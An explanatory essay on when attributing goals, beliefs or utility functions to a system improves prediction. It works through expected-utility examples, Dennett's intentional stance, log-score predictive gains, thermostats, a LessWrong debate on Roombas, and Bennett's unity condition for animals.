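# When ascribing goals or utility functions to a system improves prediction

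## Predicting a system by what it wants

People predict one another mostly by asking what the other person wants. Someone who knows that his neighbour has a noon flight and hates waiting at airports can predict roughly when she will leave home, without knowing anything about her brain. This method is called goal ascription. The predictor attributes goals, and usually beliefs, to a system and expects it to do whatever would serve those goals if those beliefs were true. Biologists also apply the method to insects, economists to firms, and engineers to machines as simple as a thermostat or as complicated as a trained neural network. How much it helps varies greatly. Ascribing a goal to a falling brick, for example, does not improve on a prediction based on gravity alone.

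### A traveller with a plane to catch

Most of the vocabulary comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. The system is the thing whose behaviour someone wants to predict, here the traveller. Her situation is the circumstances in which she has to act, including what she has learned about them, such as a traffic report on the radio. Her option set is the actions open to her at that moment. *Uncertainty* (2004), a set of lecture notes from the National University of Singapore, lists four options, which are to set out 25, 90, 120 or 1,440 minutes before the flight.

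A policy is a rule that fixes what she does in every situation she can meet, including those that never come up. Suppose the radio can report clear roads, slow traffic or a closed motorway. "Leave 120 minutes ahead whatever the radio reports" is a policy, and so is "leave 90 minutes ahead if the roads are clear, 120 if they are slow, and the day before if the motorway is closed". With four possible departures under each of three reports, she could have any of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 policies. The number of policies grows quickly in larger problems. *Sequential Decisions*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an agent that decides whether to check for smoke and then whether to make a call. These two yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 policies, because each may depend on what the agent has observed.

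A goal is a result that the predictor assumes the system acts to bring about, in this case being on the plane. A belief is something the predictor assumes the system considers true or likely about its circumstances. In the Singapore notes, the traveller's beliefs are the probabilities she gives to each of the four departures getting her there on time: 0.04, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.9999.

Her goal alone is a poor predictor of when she will leave. If she cared only about catching the plane, she would leave a full day early to have the best chance, but hardly anyone does that. She also cares about the hours she loses by leaving early, so the predictor needs a way to weigh them against the flight. A utility function does this by assigning a number to each outcome. Suppose catching the plane is worth 100 and missing it 0, with 5 subtracted for each hour between leaving home and take-off. The expected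 utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

| Leaves before the flight | Chance of catching it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 0.04 | 4 − 2.1 = 1.9 |
| 90 minutes | 0.70 | 70 − 7.5 = 62.5 |
| 120 minutes | 0.95 | 95 − 10 = 85 |
| 1,440 minutes | 0.9999 | 99.99 − 120 = −20.01 |

Innes, in *Uncertainty, Rationality, Probability*, a lecture for students at the University of Edinburgh, states that a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. With these numbers, the prediction is that the traveller leaves 120 minutes ahead. Different utilities can change that prediction. If catching the flight is worth 10,000 instead of 100, leaving a day early has an expected utility of 9,879, compared with 9,490 for leaving 120 minutes ahead. Different beliefs can change it too. Innes also describes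 a traveller who thinks that 90 minutes gives a 95% chance of catching the flight and 180 minutes a 99% chance. Under the original utilities, she should leave 90 minutes ahead, which has an expected utility of 87.5, compared with 84 for 180 minutes. A predictor who is right about what the traveller wants but wrong about what she believes can therefore still get her departure time wrong.

For a whole policy π the sum runs over every history ω that could unfold while she follows it. The same textbook writes it as

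E(u | π) = Σ u(ω) × P(ω),

where u(ω) is the utility of that history and P(ω) its probability. Decision theorists usually address this arithmetic to the traveller, as advice. A predictor does the arithmetic from outside, with numbers that he has attributed to her, and she need not have done any sums at all.

### Physical, design and intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote the best-known account of goal ascription. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three ways of predicting a thing, which he called stances, and he returned to them in *True Believers* (1981).

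Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up, the forces acting on it and the laws of nature. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance skips the material details and assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. That assumption fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, and the predictor then has to return to the physical stance.

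The intentional stance is Dennett's name for treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor works out which beliefs and then which desires the thing ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett illustrates this with a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing how it was trained or what its brain is like.

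Dennett gives rules for working out what a system ought to believe and want, since the predictor has not looked inside it. The predictor assumes that the system believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. A traveller who has read her ticket knows when her plane leaves, but she doesn't know how many people in the waiting room wear glasses, because she had no reason to care. Attributing a false belief to her requires a specific explanation, such as a friend having misread the timetable to her. For desires, the predictor starts with a basic list (survival, food, comfort, absence of pain) and adds whatever the agent believes to be a means to these. The predictor assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the estimate as the evidence requires.

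Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people tend to revise the information or priorities they ascribed to the agent before they question its rationality. If a woman leaves later than they predicted, for example, they may decide that she had not heard about the problem on the motorway, or that she never much wanted to go. This habit lets people learn from their mistakes, but it also lets them defend almost any ascription after the event, which is a good reason to credit only predictions made beforehand.

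The same person can take any of the stances towards the same object. Dennett's main example is a chess computer. A repairman takes the physical stance towards it, and a programmer who wants to improve it takes the design stance. Its opponent does best with the intentional stance. By 1971 the strongest programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict their moves by following the instructions, so a human player's best hope of predicting a move was to work out which one was most rational, given the rules and the aim of winning.

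Predictions from the physical stance, the design stance or a fixed stimulus-response rule are all mechanical, because they rely on a thing's parts, program or habits and ascribe no goals to it. The design stance is less clearly so, since Dennett points out that it relies on the idea that each part has a function, which is itself a notion of purpose. It still counts as mechanical for comparing predictions, because a person who trusts an alarm clock attributes no beliefs or desires to it.

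### What makes one prediction better than another

To say that goal ascription improves prediction is to say that it predicts better than some baseline. The weakest baseline is a random guess, which gives each of the traveller's four possible departures a probability of 1/4. A mechanical account is usually harder to beat. For example, if the neighbour has noticed that she left exactly two hours before each of her last ten flights, he can predict that she will do the same again without considering her goals.

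The comparison also needs a score. The logarithmic score is log₂ p, measured in bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event that happened. A forecaster who was certain of the truth scores 0, and each halving of p lowers the score by one bit. Unlike a count of correct guesses, this score distinguishes a forecaster who was nearly certain of the truth from one who barely leaned towards it.

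Suppose the traveller leaves 120 minutes ahead. The random guess scores log₂ (1/4) = −2 bits. Someone who reasoned from her goals and put 0.8 on 120 minutes, 0.1 on 90 and 0.05 on each of the others scores log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 bits, a predictive gain of 1.68 bits over the random guess. Suppose also that the neighbour, relying on habit alone, put 0.9 on 120 minutes. He scores −0.15 bits, so the gain from goal ascription over his prediction is −0.17 bits. The traveller and her goals are the same in both comparisons, so a figure for predictive gain means little unless the baseline is known.

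Ascribing goals can also predict worse than chance. If she had left 90 minutes ahead, the forecaster who reasoned from her goals would have scored log₂ 0.1 = −3.32 bits, which is 1.32 bits worse than the random guess. If he had given that departure no probability at all, his score would have been minus infinity. The logarithmic score penalises misplaced confidence severely, and a forecaster maximises his average score by stating the probabilities he really holds. Scores can also be added across a series of forecasts, such as those for a hundred journeys.

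A forecaster can do much better than chance without predicting the exact act. Dennett notes that a chess player usually has very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. If a position has 36 legal moves and six are sensible, a forecaster who spreads nearly all his probability evenly over those six gives each about 1/6, while a random guess gives each 1/36. He gains close to 2.6 bits over the random guess whenever the player chooses one of the six.

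The discussion so far leaves out how much work a prediction takes. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy considered a program whose complete listing the predictor has. Simulating the program and its surroundings would reveal everything it will do, without reference to beliefs. But the simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and the predictor might not know what state to start it from. By ascribing beliefs to the program, the predictor may be able to work out its behaviour without a computer. Dennett thought much the same about predicting the chess machine's moves from its physics, which would work in principle but take a hopeless amount of effort.

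In cases like these, ascribing goals is more accurate than the mechanical accounts people can use in practice, but not more accurate than a perfect one. An engineer with the program's code and a fast enough computer may gain nothing from ascribing goals, while a user with neither may gain a great deal. The two can therefore disagree about whether goals help with prediction without disagreeing about the program.

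### The thermostat

The thermostat is a common example in discussions of goal ascription because it is easy to understand. McCarthy describes a simple one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes nothing else to it, not even a belief about whether the heat is on.

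We can ask whether this device has goals, whether we can describe it as having them, and whether that description helps predict its behavior. People often confuse these questions, but they have different answers.

Writers disagree about whether a thermostat has goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) reports that some count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others hold that a thermostat at most behaves in some ways as if it were one. The paper leaves that dispute open and studies "as-if" agency, meaning the fit between what a system does and what a rational agent with certain goals and beliefs would do. Dennett was similarly cautious in 1971, when he defined an intentional system by whether ascribing goals and beliefs to it successfully predicts its behaviour, not by what it really has inside. In *True Believers* he went further, claiming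 that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer.

Describing a thing as having goals is far easier than improving predictions by doing so, and the fact that it can be described this way carries almost no information. Dennett imagines that the lectern in his lecture room is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world, and desires above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett already knew that it would and chose the beliefs and desires to match. The ascription gains zero bits over the baseline "it will stay where it is". McGregor and colleagues prove within their own framework that every system can be described in terms of goals and beliefs, though the description may be trivial.

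Testing whether a goal description improves prediction requires a baseline and a score, but not a theory of mind. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett for AI safety researchers, recommends that people ask how far it makes sense to treat an AI system as an agent, given the information they have, instead of debating whether it "is an agent". McCarthy made a related distinction between legitimate ascriptions, which express the same information about a machine as they would about a person, and useful ones, which help someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but unnecessary for studying thermostats, because people can understand how the device works without doing so.

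## The argument from the range of behaviour

Thirty years after McCarthy's paper, commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued about the thermostat again. They were responding to Wei Dai's post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), which asked why human preferences seem to divide into beliefs and values. One commenter gave a different reason why ascribing goals to a thermostat is of little use, namely that it can do very few things.

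### Motives and thermostats

Tim Tyler held that a utility function can represent any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce. He counted among these the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. Richard Kennaway asked him to write down the thermostat's utility function, and objected that anyone can fit such a function to any system by assigning 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Tyler replied that Pythagoras's theorem is also a tautology and is still useful. He said that dividing a system into a utility function and beliefs shows which part stays fixed, which part the environment can change, and where the system will steer events. He thought that people care about one another's motives because motives help them understand behaviour, and that a utility function is worth knowing for the same reason.

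Silas Barta answered that this does not follow. He argued that motives are useful because people are "capable of a very wide range of behavior" and a predictor needs a quick way to narrow the possibilities. A predictor who knows what result someone wants can consider only the actions that could produce it. A thermostat has a few pre-programmed actions, and its form shows what they are, so the predictor doesn't have to search a long list. Barta nevertheless credited Tyler with helping to clarify when a utility function is a useful description.

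Step by step, Barta's argument is:

1. A person can do a very large number of things.
2. Only a small share of them would bring about the result she wants, so a predictor who knows what she wants can ignore the rest.
3. A thermostat can do only a few things, and anyone who knows how it works already knows which.
4. Therefore, knowing the goal helps a great deal in predicting the person and hardly at all in predicting the thermostat.

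The claim about the thermostat combines two reasons, that it can do few things and that its behaviour is already easy to predict, and either can hold without the other. A sealed box with a single switch can do only two things, but someone who has never seen one before can't predict when it will do either. An engineer who can run a copy of a program can predict its output even if it has thousands of possible outputs.

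### The saving in bits

Suppose a traveller could go to any of 128 places, and could reach each of them in eight ways, by different roads or vehicles. She has 1,024 possible acts, and eight of them get her to the airport. A forecaster who knows nothing about her gives each act a probability of 1/1,024 and scores −10 bits whatever she does. Another forecaster knows that she wants to be at the airport and knows the ways to get there, so he divides his probability equally among those eight acts and scores log₂ (1/8) = −3 bits. Knowing her goal improves his score by 7 bits, and the remaining 3 bits are his uncertainty about how she will travel.

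In general, if a system has N possible acts and K of them serve its goal, knowing the goal saves

log₂ N − log₂ K = log₂ (N/K) bits.

The saving is largest when only one act serves the goal, and it can never exceed log₂ N bits. It also depends on the forecaster being right about the goal. If he is only 90% sure that she wants to go to the airport, and spreads the other 10% over the remaining 1,016 acts, he gains 6.85 bits when she goes there and loses 3.31 bits when she goes anywhere else. If he is right nine times in ten, he gains an average of 5.83 bits per forecast.

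Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, used almost the same calculation for a different purpose in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), to measure how strongly a process pushes the world towards outcomes it prefers. His measure is the base-two logarithm of one divided by the probability that a random selection would produce an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. A later essay, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, explains this probability as the number of outcomes that good or better, divided by the number of possible outcomes. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes therefore takes log₂ (8/2) = 2 bits. Our traveller, if she prefers the airport to the other 127 places, achieves 7 bits by getting there.

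Yudkowsky's figure measures what the traveller accomplishes, while predictive gain measures how much an observer's forecast of her improves. The two agree here because the observer knows where she wants to go. If the observer didn't know her destination, knowing that she was skilled at reaching it would not improve the forecast.

A thermostat can either turn the heat on or turn it off, so a random guess about its action scores −1 bit. A forecaster who ascribes to it the goal of a warm room, and the belief that the room is cold, puts all the probability on "on" and scores 0. This 1-bit improvement is the largest possible for a choice between two equally likely actions. But a forecaster who uses the rule "heat when cold" also scores 0, so ascribing the goal gains nothing over the rule.

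### Two actions and many policies

These calculations count the acts open to a system at one moment, which can badly understate how much there is to predict. A trader who can only buy or sell has two acts at any moment, but if she faces ten different market conditions over time, she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies for responding to them, as many as the traveller had acts. In general, the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of situations. With 20 situations the trader has 1,048,576 policies, and with 250, roughly one for each trading day of a year, she has about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵.

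A forecaster can still save at most 1 bit on each of her decisions, but the savings add up. If he knows that she wants to make money and in which of the ten conditions she expects prices to rise, he can predict all ten decisions and save 10 bits. A small option set therefore does not show that goals are useless for prediction.

The same way of counting applies to the thermostat, which is a problem for Barta's argument. Suppose its thermometer distinguishes the 41 whole degrees from 0 to 40. With two actions at each reading, it could have any of 2⁴¹ policies, or about 2.2 trillion. Most would be absurd, such as heating the room only when the temperature is a prime number. People don't expect this because they know that a thermostat heats below some threshold and not above it. That knowledge leaves 42 policies, one for each place the threshold could fall, and reading the dial leaves one. The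 thermostat is easy to predict because of what people know about it, and its small number of actions would not be enough to make it so.

The quantity that matters is therefore the range of behaviour, meaning the number of policies the system could have had, as far as the predictor knows beforehand. That range may be enormous for someone who finds an unlabelled box wired to a boiler. He could save 41 bits over the 41 temperatures by ascribing to the box the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but he could save just as many with the rule "heat below 20", so the goal still has no advantage. When the range is wide, a goal can improve prediction, but a mechanical rule may improve it just as much.

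A person's range of behaviour can also be narrow, even when she is free to choose. The neighbour who relied on the traveller's habit gave her usual departure a probability of 0.9. If he spreads the rest evenly over the other three departures, and his probabilities are accurate, a perfect forecaster would beat him by an average of only 0.63 bits. The same forecaster would beat someone who thought all four departures equally likely by 2 bits, so the neighbour has much less left to learn about when she will leave.

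Dennett imagines making a thermostat more like a person by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys the fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. He wanted to show how the thermostat's internal states could come to be about heat and the particular room it is in, whereas the simple version could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

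The additions also widen its range of behaviour. With two heat settings, four fuels, eight dealers and a choice of whether to check the weather stripping, it has 2 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 128 possible acts. If it can distinguish eight situations, it has 128⁸ policies, or about 72 quadrillion. A forecaster can now save up to 7 bits on each decision, but the rule "heat when cold" saves only one. If he also knows the prices, ascribing the goal of keeping people warm cheaply may help him predict which fuel the system will choose and which dealer it will buy from.

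### How finely to describe an act

Counting acts also requires a list of them, and different people may draw up different lists. Dennett considers a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Indefinitely many movements of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords would place the same order. If each counts as a separate act, his range of behaviour can be made arbitrarily large.

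This is harmless if the finer description divides every act equally. Suppose an observer also records which of four tunes the traveller hums on the way. She now has 4,096 possible acts, and 32 of them take her to the airport. The ratio is still 128 to 1, so knowing her goal still saves 7 bits. The remaining uncertainty has grown from 3 bits to 5, because knowing her goal does not help predict the tune.

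An uneven description does change the result. If the observer lists the eight ways to the airport separately but groups every other trip under "goes somewhere else", his list has nine entries. A random guess gives each entry a probability of 1/9, knowing her goal raises the probability of each way to the airport to 1/8, and the saving falls to 0.17 bits. If he lists only "goes to the airport" and "goes somewhere else", the saving is 1 bit, the same as for the thermostat.

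The remedy is to stop giving every entry on a list the same probability. Suppose that, before learning the traveller's goal, the forecaster gives all the acts that serve it a combined probability of P. When he learns the goal, he rules out the other acts and divides the probability of each remaining act by P, so that they add up to 1. His saving is

log₂ (1/P) bits,

whichever of those acts she chooses. If he thought beforehand that she had a 1 in 128 chance of going to the airport, he saves 7 bits however he lists the trips. This version also applies to policies, where P is the probability he gave beforehand to all the policies that serve the goal.

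Dividing by P doesn't change how likely the acts that serve the goal are relative to one another. A utility function can also rank those acts. If the traveller dislikes changing trains, and only two of the eight ways to the airport avoid it, a forecaster who knows this can save another 2 bits.

The choice of description still determines what a prediction is about. Dennett points out that nobody can reliably predict a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words by ascribing goals to them, but one can be very confident that a particular trader won't buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against his party. Dennett sees this lack of detail as a strength, because it lets people chain predictions together. For example, anyone could predict what would happen if the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, without knowing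 how any person involved would move. The president would confer with the cabinet and relieve him of his duties, newspapers would report it, and readers would write letters about the editorials.

### The lectern as the limiting case

Ascribing a desire to Dennett's lectern did not improve prediction because the lectern has, as far as its audience knows, only one behaviour. They already give that behaviour a probability of 1, so the gain is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Even with the thermostat, a person who knew nothing about it could gain 1 bit on each decision.

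Dennett's other complaint, that people tailor the lectern's desires to what they already know, also applies to systems with a wide range of behaviour. Suppose an observer sees the traveller take the number 12 bus to the florist, and then says she wanted to do exactly that. The desire he ascribes matches one act out of 1,024, but he chose it from 1,024 equally tailored desires after seeing what she did, so he has not saved any bits.

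People may be unsure whether the lectern will still be in the hall next week, because they don't know whether the porters will move it. Anyone who took seriously its supposed desire to stay where it is might expect it to resist being carried out, or to find its way back, and would predict worse than someone who ascribed no goal to it.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion tried to find beliefs and values in a weight on a damped spring, which returns to its resting position after someone pushes it away. The spring's force both carries the information that the weight is out of place and moves it back, so the commenter could not separate what the system "believes" from what it "values". The weight moves differently depending on where someone puts it, but a predictor who knows the spring's stiffness, the mass and the damping has only one policy to consider. Ascribing a goal to the weight therefore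 improves prediction as little as ascribing one to the lectern.

### Wide ranges that a goal does not narrow

Ascribing a goal to a system can improve prediction only slightly if the system's range of behaviour is narrow, but a wide range does not guarantee a large improvement. A Geiger counter clicks when it detects radiation. If we divide a period into 100 short intervals and record whether the counter clicks in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Someone who ascribes to the counter the goal of reporting radiation will correctly expect more clicks near a radioactive source, but so will anyone who knows what a Geiger counter is for. Neither can predict which intervals will contain a click, because the timing of radioactive decay is random.

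Some goals rule out hardly any actions. On an ordinary morning, perhaps 1,020 of the traveller's 1,024 possible acts are compatible with surviving, so knowing that she wants to survive saves less than 0.006 bits. If her house is on fire and only eight acts get her out, knowing that she wants to survive saves 7 bits. Almost everyone has the basic desires in Dennett's list, such as survival and absence of pain, so ascribing them often does little to predict what someone will do next, though how much it helps depends on the person's situation.

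The predictor must also be able to work out which acts serve the goal. A beginner watching a chess master knows that she wants to win. But if he cannot tell a good move from a bad one, he still has to give each of her 36 legal moves a probability of 1/36, so knowing her goal does not help him predict the next one. The trader is hard to predict for a similar reason. Whenever someone buys a share, someone else sells it, and both presumably want to make money. To predict which of them will buy, a forecaster has to know what each believes about the price.

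Even if an observer correctly identifies the acts that would achieve a goal, the system may do something else. In the LessWrong discussion, Tyler treated cleaning floors as the Roomba's own goal, since its designers made it for that. Kennaway disagreed. His Roomba could detect an unusually dirty patch of floor and give it extra attention, but it could not tell whether the room was clean, and it kept going until its battery ran out or he switched it off. Someone who ascribed to it the goal of a clean room might wrongly expect it to stop once the room was clean. The goal of removing heavy dirt wherever it finds it gives better predictions.

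Tyler and Barta had a related disagreement about dogs. Tyler said that knowing an animal likes food and sex, and doesn't like being hit, provides many insights into its behaviour and is much simpler than modelling its nervous system. Barta granted that it provides some insight, but argued that a dog decides to bark too quickly to have calculated the expected utility of barking, and that the shortcuts in its brain skew its behaviour in predictable ways. His objection matters for prediction only where the shortcuts make the dog act differently from what its goals would suggest. If they usually lead it to food, we can predict its behaviour from its liking for food without knowing how it decides, but if they make it bark at a harmless visitor every morning, we will do better by learning the habit.

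### The argument corrected

Barta was right that ascribing a goal helps a predictor by ruling out possibilities, and that it cannot help much when there are few to rule out. But he needs to count policies instead of actions, and only the policies that are still possible given what the predictor already knows. He also needs to assign them probabilities, so that the result does not depend on how finely someone describes each act.

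If the baseline already predicts the system almost perfectly, ascribing a goal can add almost nothing on average. This holds for a thermostat whose workings the predictor understands, for a lectern, and for a traveller with completely regular habits. If the baseline leaves a wide range of behaviour open, the gain can be large, provided that the policies serving the goal seemed improbable beforehand, the predictor can work out which they are, and the system follows one of them. For the gain to be large compared with a mechanical account as well as a random guess, the predictor must also have no mechanical rule that excludes the same policies. "Heat when cold" is such a rule for the ordinary thermostat, but it does not help predict where Dennett's improved one will buy its fuel.

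## Many means to one end

Ascribing a goal to a thermostat adds nothing because the rule "heat when cold" already covers what the thermostat does. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), and again in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), that people should ascribe a goal to a system only when the goal unites episodes of behavior that no single mechanical rule unites. He called this requirement the unity condition.

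### Tentacles and rabbits

Bennett imagines an aquatic animal that, whenever it detects a certain chemical, waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth. The same kind of stimulus always sets off the same kind of movement, so one rule covers every episode. Bennett therefore sees no grounds for saying that the animal wants food and thinks this movement will provide some.

Another animal gets food in many ways. A smell, a sound or a glimpse may alert it to its prey, and it may then run, swim, climb, leap or keep still. The cues are alike only in being evidence that the animal can do something to get food, and its responses are alike only in being likely to get it. Anyone describing the whole class of episodes therefore needs the notion of getting food, and Bennett takes this as the justification for ascribing to the animal the goal of getting food.

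*Folk-Psychological Explanations* defines the terms more exactly. Stimuli belong to one sensory kind if they are alike in themselves, and to one evidential kind if they indicate the same thing. Movements belong to one motor kind if the body moves in the same way, and to one instrumental kind if they tend to have the same result. A mechanical rule links one sensory kind to one motor kind. A goal passes the test when the stimuli the animal receives belong to one evidential kind but not to one sensory kind.

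What counts as one sensory kind depends on the animal's senses. Suppose it reacts whenever another animal nearby is frightened. A human observer may see a trembling deer on one occasion and a bolting hare on another, with nothing in common but fear. But if all frightened animals give off the same smell and the observed animal detects it, its behaviour follows one rule: it reacts to that smell.

Bennett grants that chemistry could in principle explain each episode, and more deeply than a want could. But he thinks a chemist who took the episodes one at a time would miss what they have in common, and could not make forecasts such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". This limit applies only to people who lack a complete list of the animal's mechanisms, or the time to work through it. The unity condition picks out the systems for which that list is very long, and hardly anyone who has to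 predict such a system has all of it.

### Why the thermostat fails

We can describe a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit as doing what it can to keep the room close to 68, or as having a switch that closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70. Both descriptions cover exactly the same episodes, and the second mentions no goal. Bennett concludes that the goal description is false. Whether or not it is false, it predicts the thermostat's behavior no better than the switch rule does.

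Counting the thermostat's actions leads to the same result, but this method gives the wrong result for other systems. Bennett's example is a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. If the tongue can go in 100 directions and to 20 distances, the chameleon has 2,000 possible acts. Suppose one fairly simple mechanism sets the tongue's direction and reach by the fly's position. A single rule with a few adjustable settings then covers all 2,000 acts, and Bennett counts such a rule as one mechanism. He expects thoughtful people who learned of it to say "Oh, so that's all it was!"

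An animal that can only make or not make a single movement has no more actions than the thermostat. It can still pass the test if many different sights, smells and sounds set off the movement and share nothing except that each is evidence of food within reach, because then no single rule about stimuli covers them all. Bennett made this point in reply to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who had objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want to catch them.

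Knowing a single threshold was enough to predict the thermostat because its readings all lie on one scale. The food-getter responds to clues that share no such scale, such as a rustle in the grass and a footprint. Someone who knows that it responds to the rustle cannot infer that it responds to the footprint unless he thinks of both as signs of a rabbit.

Bennett treats passing as a matter of degree. He accepts a goal that covers thousands of different mechanisms, rejects one that coincides with a single mechanism, and calls the many cases in between permissible but not very good. He also insists that the facts about the mechanism settle the matter, even if nobody knows them. The philosopher Donald Davidson had taken him to mean that a scientist's discovery could make an animal lose its wants. But what people know does matter for prediction, as it did for the engineer and the user of McCarthy's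 program.

Critics also asked how anyone could be confident that no single mechanism controls an animal, given how little people know about nervous systems. Bennett answers that the behaviour itself is good evidence. Running, digging, biting and keeping quiet use different muscles, or the same muscles differently, and the clues reach the animal through different senses. It would be very surprising if one simple link produced all this behaviour.

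### Flies, bark and leopards

So far the account assumes that the animal can get food whenever it tries to, but real animals make mistakes. Bennett considers an animal that captures and eats flies but sometimes takes in a piece of windblown bark about the size and shape of a fly. A description of the form "it does what will get it food" doesn't cover this case, because no food was available.

His remedy is what he calls the comparison set. For any episode, this set contains the environments that resemble the actual one closely enough, given the animal's senses, and in which the animal can do something to get food. In the amended description, the animal moves on each occasion in a way that would probably bring it food if its environment belonged to the comparison set. An environment with a fly in place of the bark belongs to the set, and snapping would have caught the fly, so the snap at the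 bark counts as food-getting that went wrong.

But the observer could equally say that the animal wants small dark objects and made no mistake. Dennett thought that only facts about evolution could settle such questions. Bennett proposes looking at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it has other ways of getting flies and passes up other chances to eat bark, then flies are the goal and the bark was an error. If it has no other dealings with either, perhaps nobody should ascribe a goal to this behaviour. His proposal suits forecasting well because the two ascriptions lead to the same forecast about the next speck that blows past, but to opposite forecasts about a piece of bark lying in front of the animal, and its response to the bark can show which is wrong.

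Bennett applies the same reasoning to a monkey that gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. The monkey may want its companions to believe that there is a leopard, or it may only want them up a tree. Calls made when they are all in trees already seem to favour the first goal, but Bennett points out that the second still covers every case if the monkey wants them to be in a tree, whether they climb one or stay put. To support the first goal, the monkey would have to call in situations where the useful responses to a leopard varied so much that only "whatever suits the news of a leopard" described them all. Bennett doubts that any nonhuman animal will ever meet this standard.

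In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett describes how a "killjoy" rival could defeat even a modest ascription. Someone may think an animal has the goal of escaping from leopards because it does whatever its situation allows to escape them. The killjoy shows that a description without goals also covers the same class of events.

### From old means to new ones

Suppose an observer has watched the food-getter run, swim and climb after its prey. Now a clue he has never seen it use shows that there is food underground, which the animal would have to dig to reach. A list of the links he has observed between stimulus and movement doesn't cover this case, but if he ascribes to the animal the goal of getting food, he will predict that it digs. Ascribing a goal holds the most promise in cases like this, but Bennett came to think that in 1976 he had given no reason to trust the prediction.

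But a pattern can be a coincidence. Bennett describes a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. They are exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true of every such city he knows so far, but it gives no reason to expect that he will hate the next one he learns about. Similarly, an animal's mechanisms might all help it get food only by coincidence. If a freak mutation had produced them all at once, seeing some of them at work would be no evidence that the animal had others.

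Bennett offers two reasons, each sufficient on its own, why the pattern is normally no coincidence. First, the animal's mechanisms evolved because they helped its ancestors get food, so discovering several makes it more likely that there are others with the same effect. Second, an animal that seeks food and can learn from experience which movements produce it has probably had experiences that the observer did not see, and may well have discovered digging.

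The two reasons support different forecasts. If the animal had evolved but could not learn, there would be little reason to expect a good response to something new to the species, because selection could have prepared it only for clues its ancestors had met often enough. If it can learn, the animal itself must have met the clue, or something from which it could generalise. A forecaster who knows that a system has reached the same result in many ways also needs some reason to think that whatever produced those ways has produced others.

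### A marble in a bowl

Long before this exchange, philosophers of science, including Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, had tried to identify goal-directed behaviour from the behaviour alone. They settled on two marks, plasticity and persistence. A system shows plasticity if it reaches the same end from many starting points or by many routes. It shows persistence if it still reaches that end after something has pushed it off course. A traveller shows plasticity if she can get to the airport from any part of the city, and persistence if she gets there by a side street when she finds the motorway closed.

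A marble in a bowl also shows plasticity and persistence. It ends up at the bottom wherever on the inside it is released, and it rolls back if someone flicks it up the side. Few people want to say that the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom, so the usual conclusion is that plasticity and persistence are too broad as criteria for having a goal.

The unity condition excludes the marble for the same reason it excludes the chameleon. The marble's journeys differ in where they start and how hard it was flicked, but one law of motion covers them all once those numbers are filled in. The same is true of the weight on a damped spring, so the condition excludes it too. The number of starting points a system can handle therefore matters less than whether a single rule can cover them with the starting point as an input.

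The marble and the traveller also respond differently to some obstacles. If someone glues a ridge across the side of the bowl, the marble comes to rest behind it, even though it could reach the bottom by first rolling a little way up and around. The traveller turns back from a closed road, even though this leads away from the airport for a while. Anyone who predicted the marble's path from its "goal" would wrongly expect it to go around the ridge.

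In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett makes a more general complaint about definitions of this kind. He argues that attempts to define a goal purely as a pattern in behaviour, without suggesting that the animal acts as it does because of the goal, have failed badly, and he cites Nagel and the psychologist Edward Tolman. Joe's forty cities show why this matters to a forecaster. A pattern describes what has happened, and the forecaster needs some reason to expect it to continue.

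### A cleaning robot in the air

A Roomba lifted off the floor keeps turning its wheels as though it were still cleaning a room. A commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* offered this as a sign that the robot has no real values. Another replied that a person can be in the same position. For example, a man might be hired to find misprints in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and email them in every day, by an employer who gave a false name, will never pay him and doesn't read the emails. He works hard and achieves nothing, but he certainly has goals.

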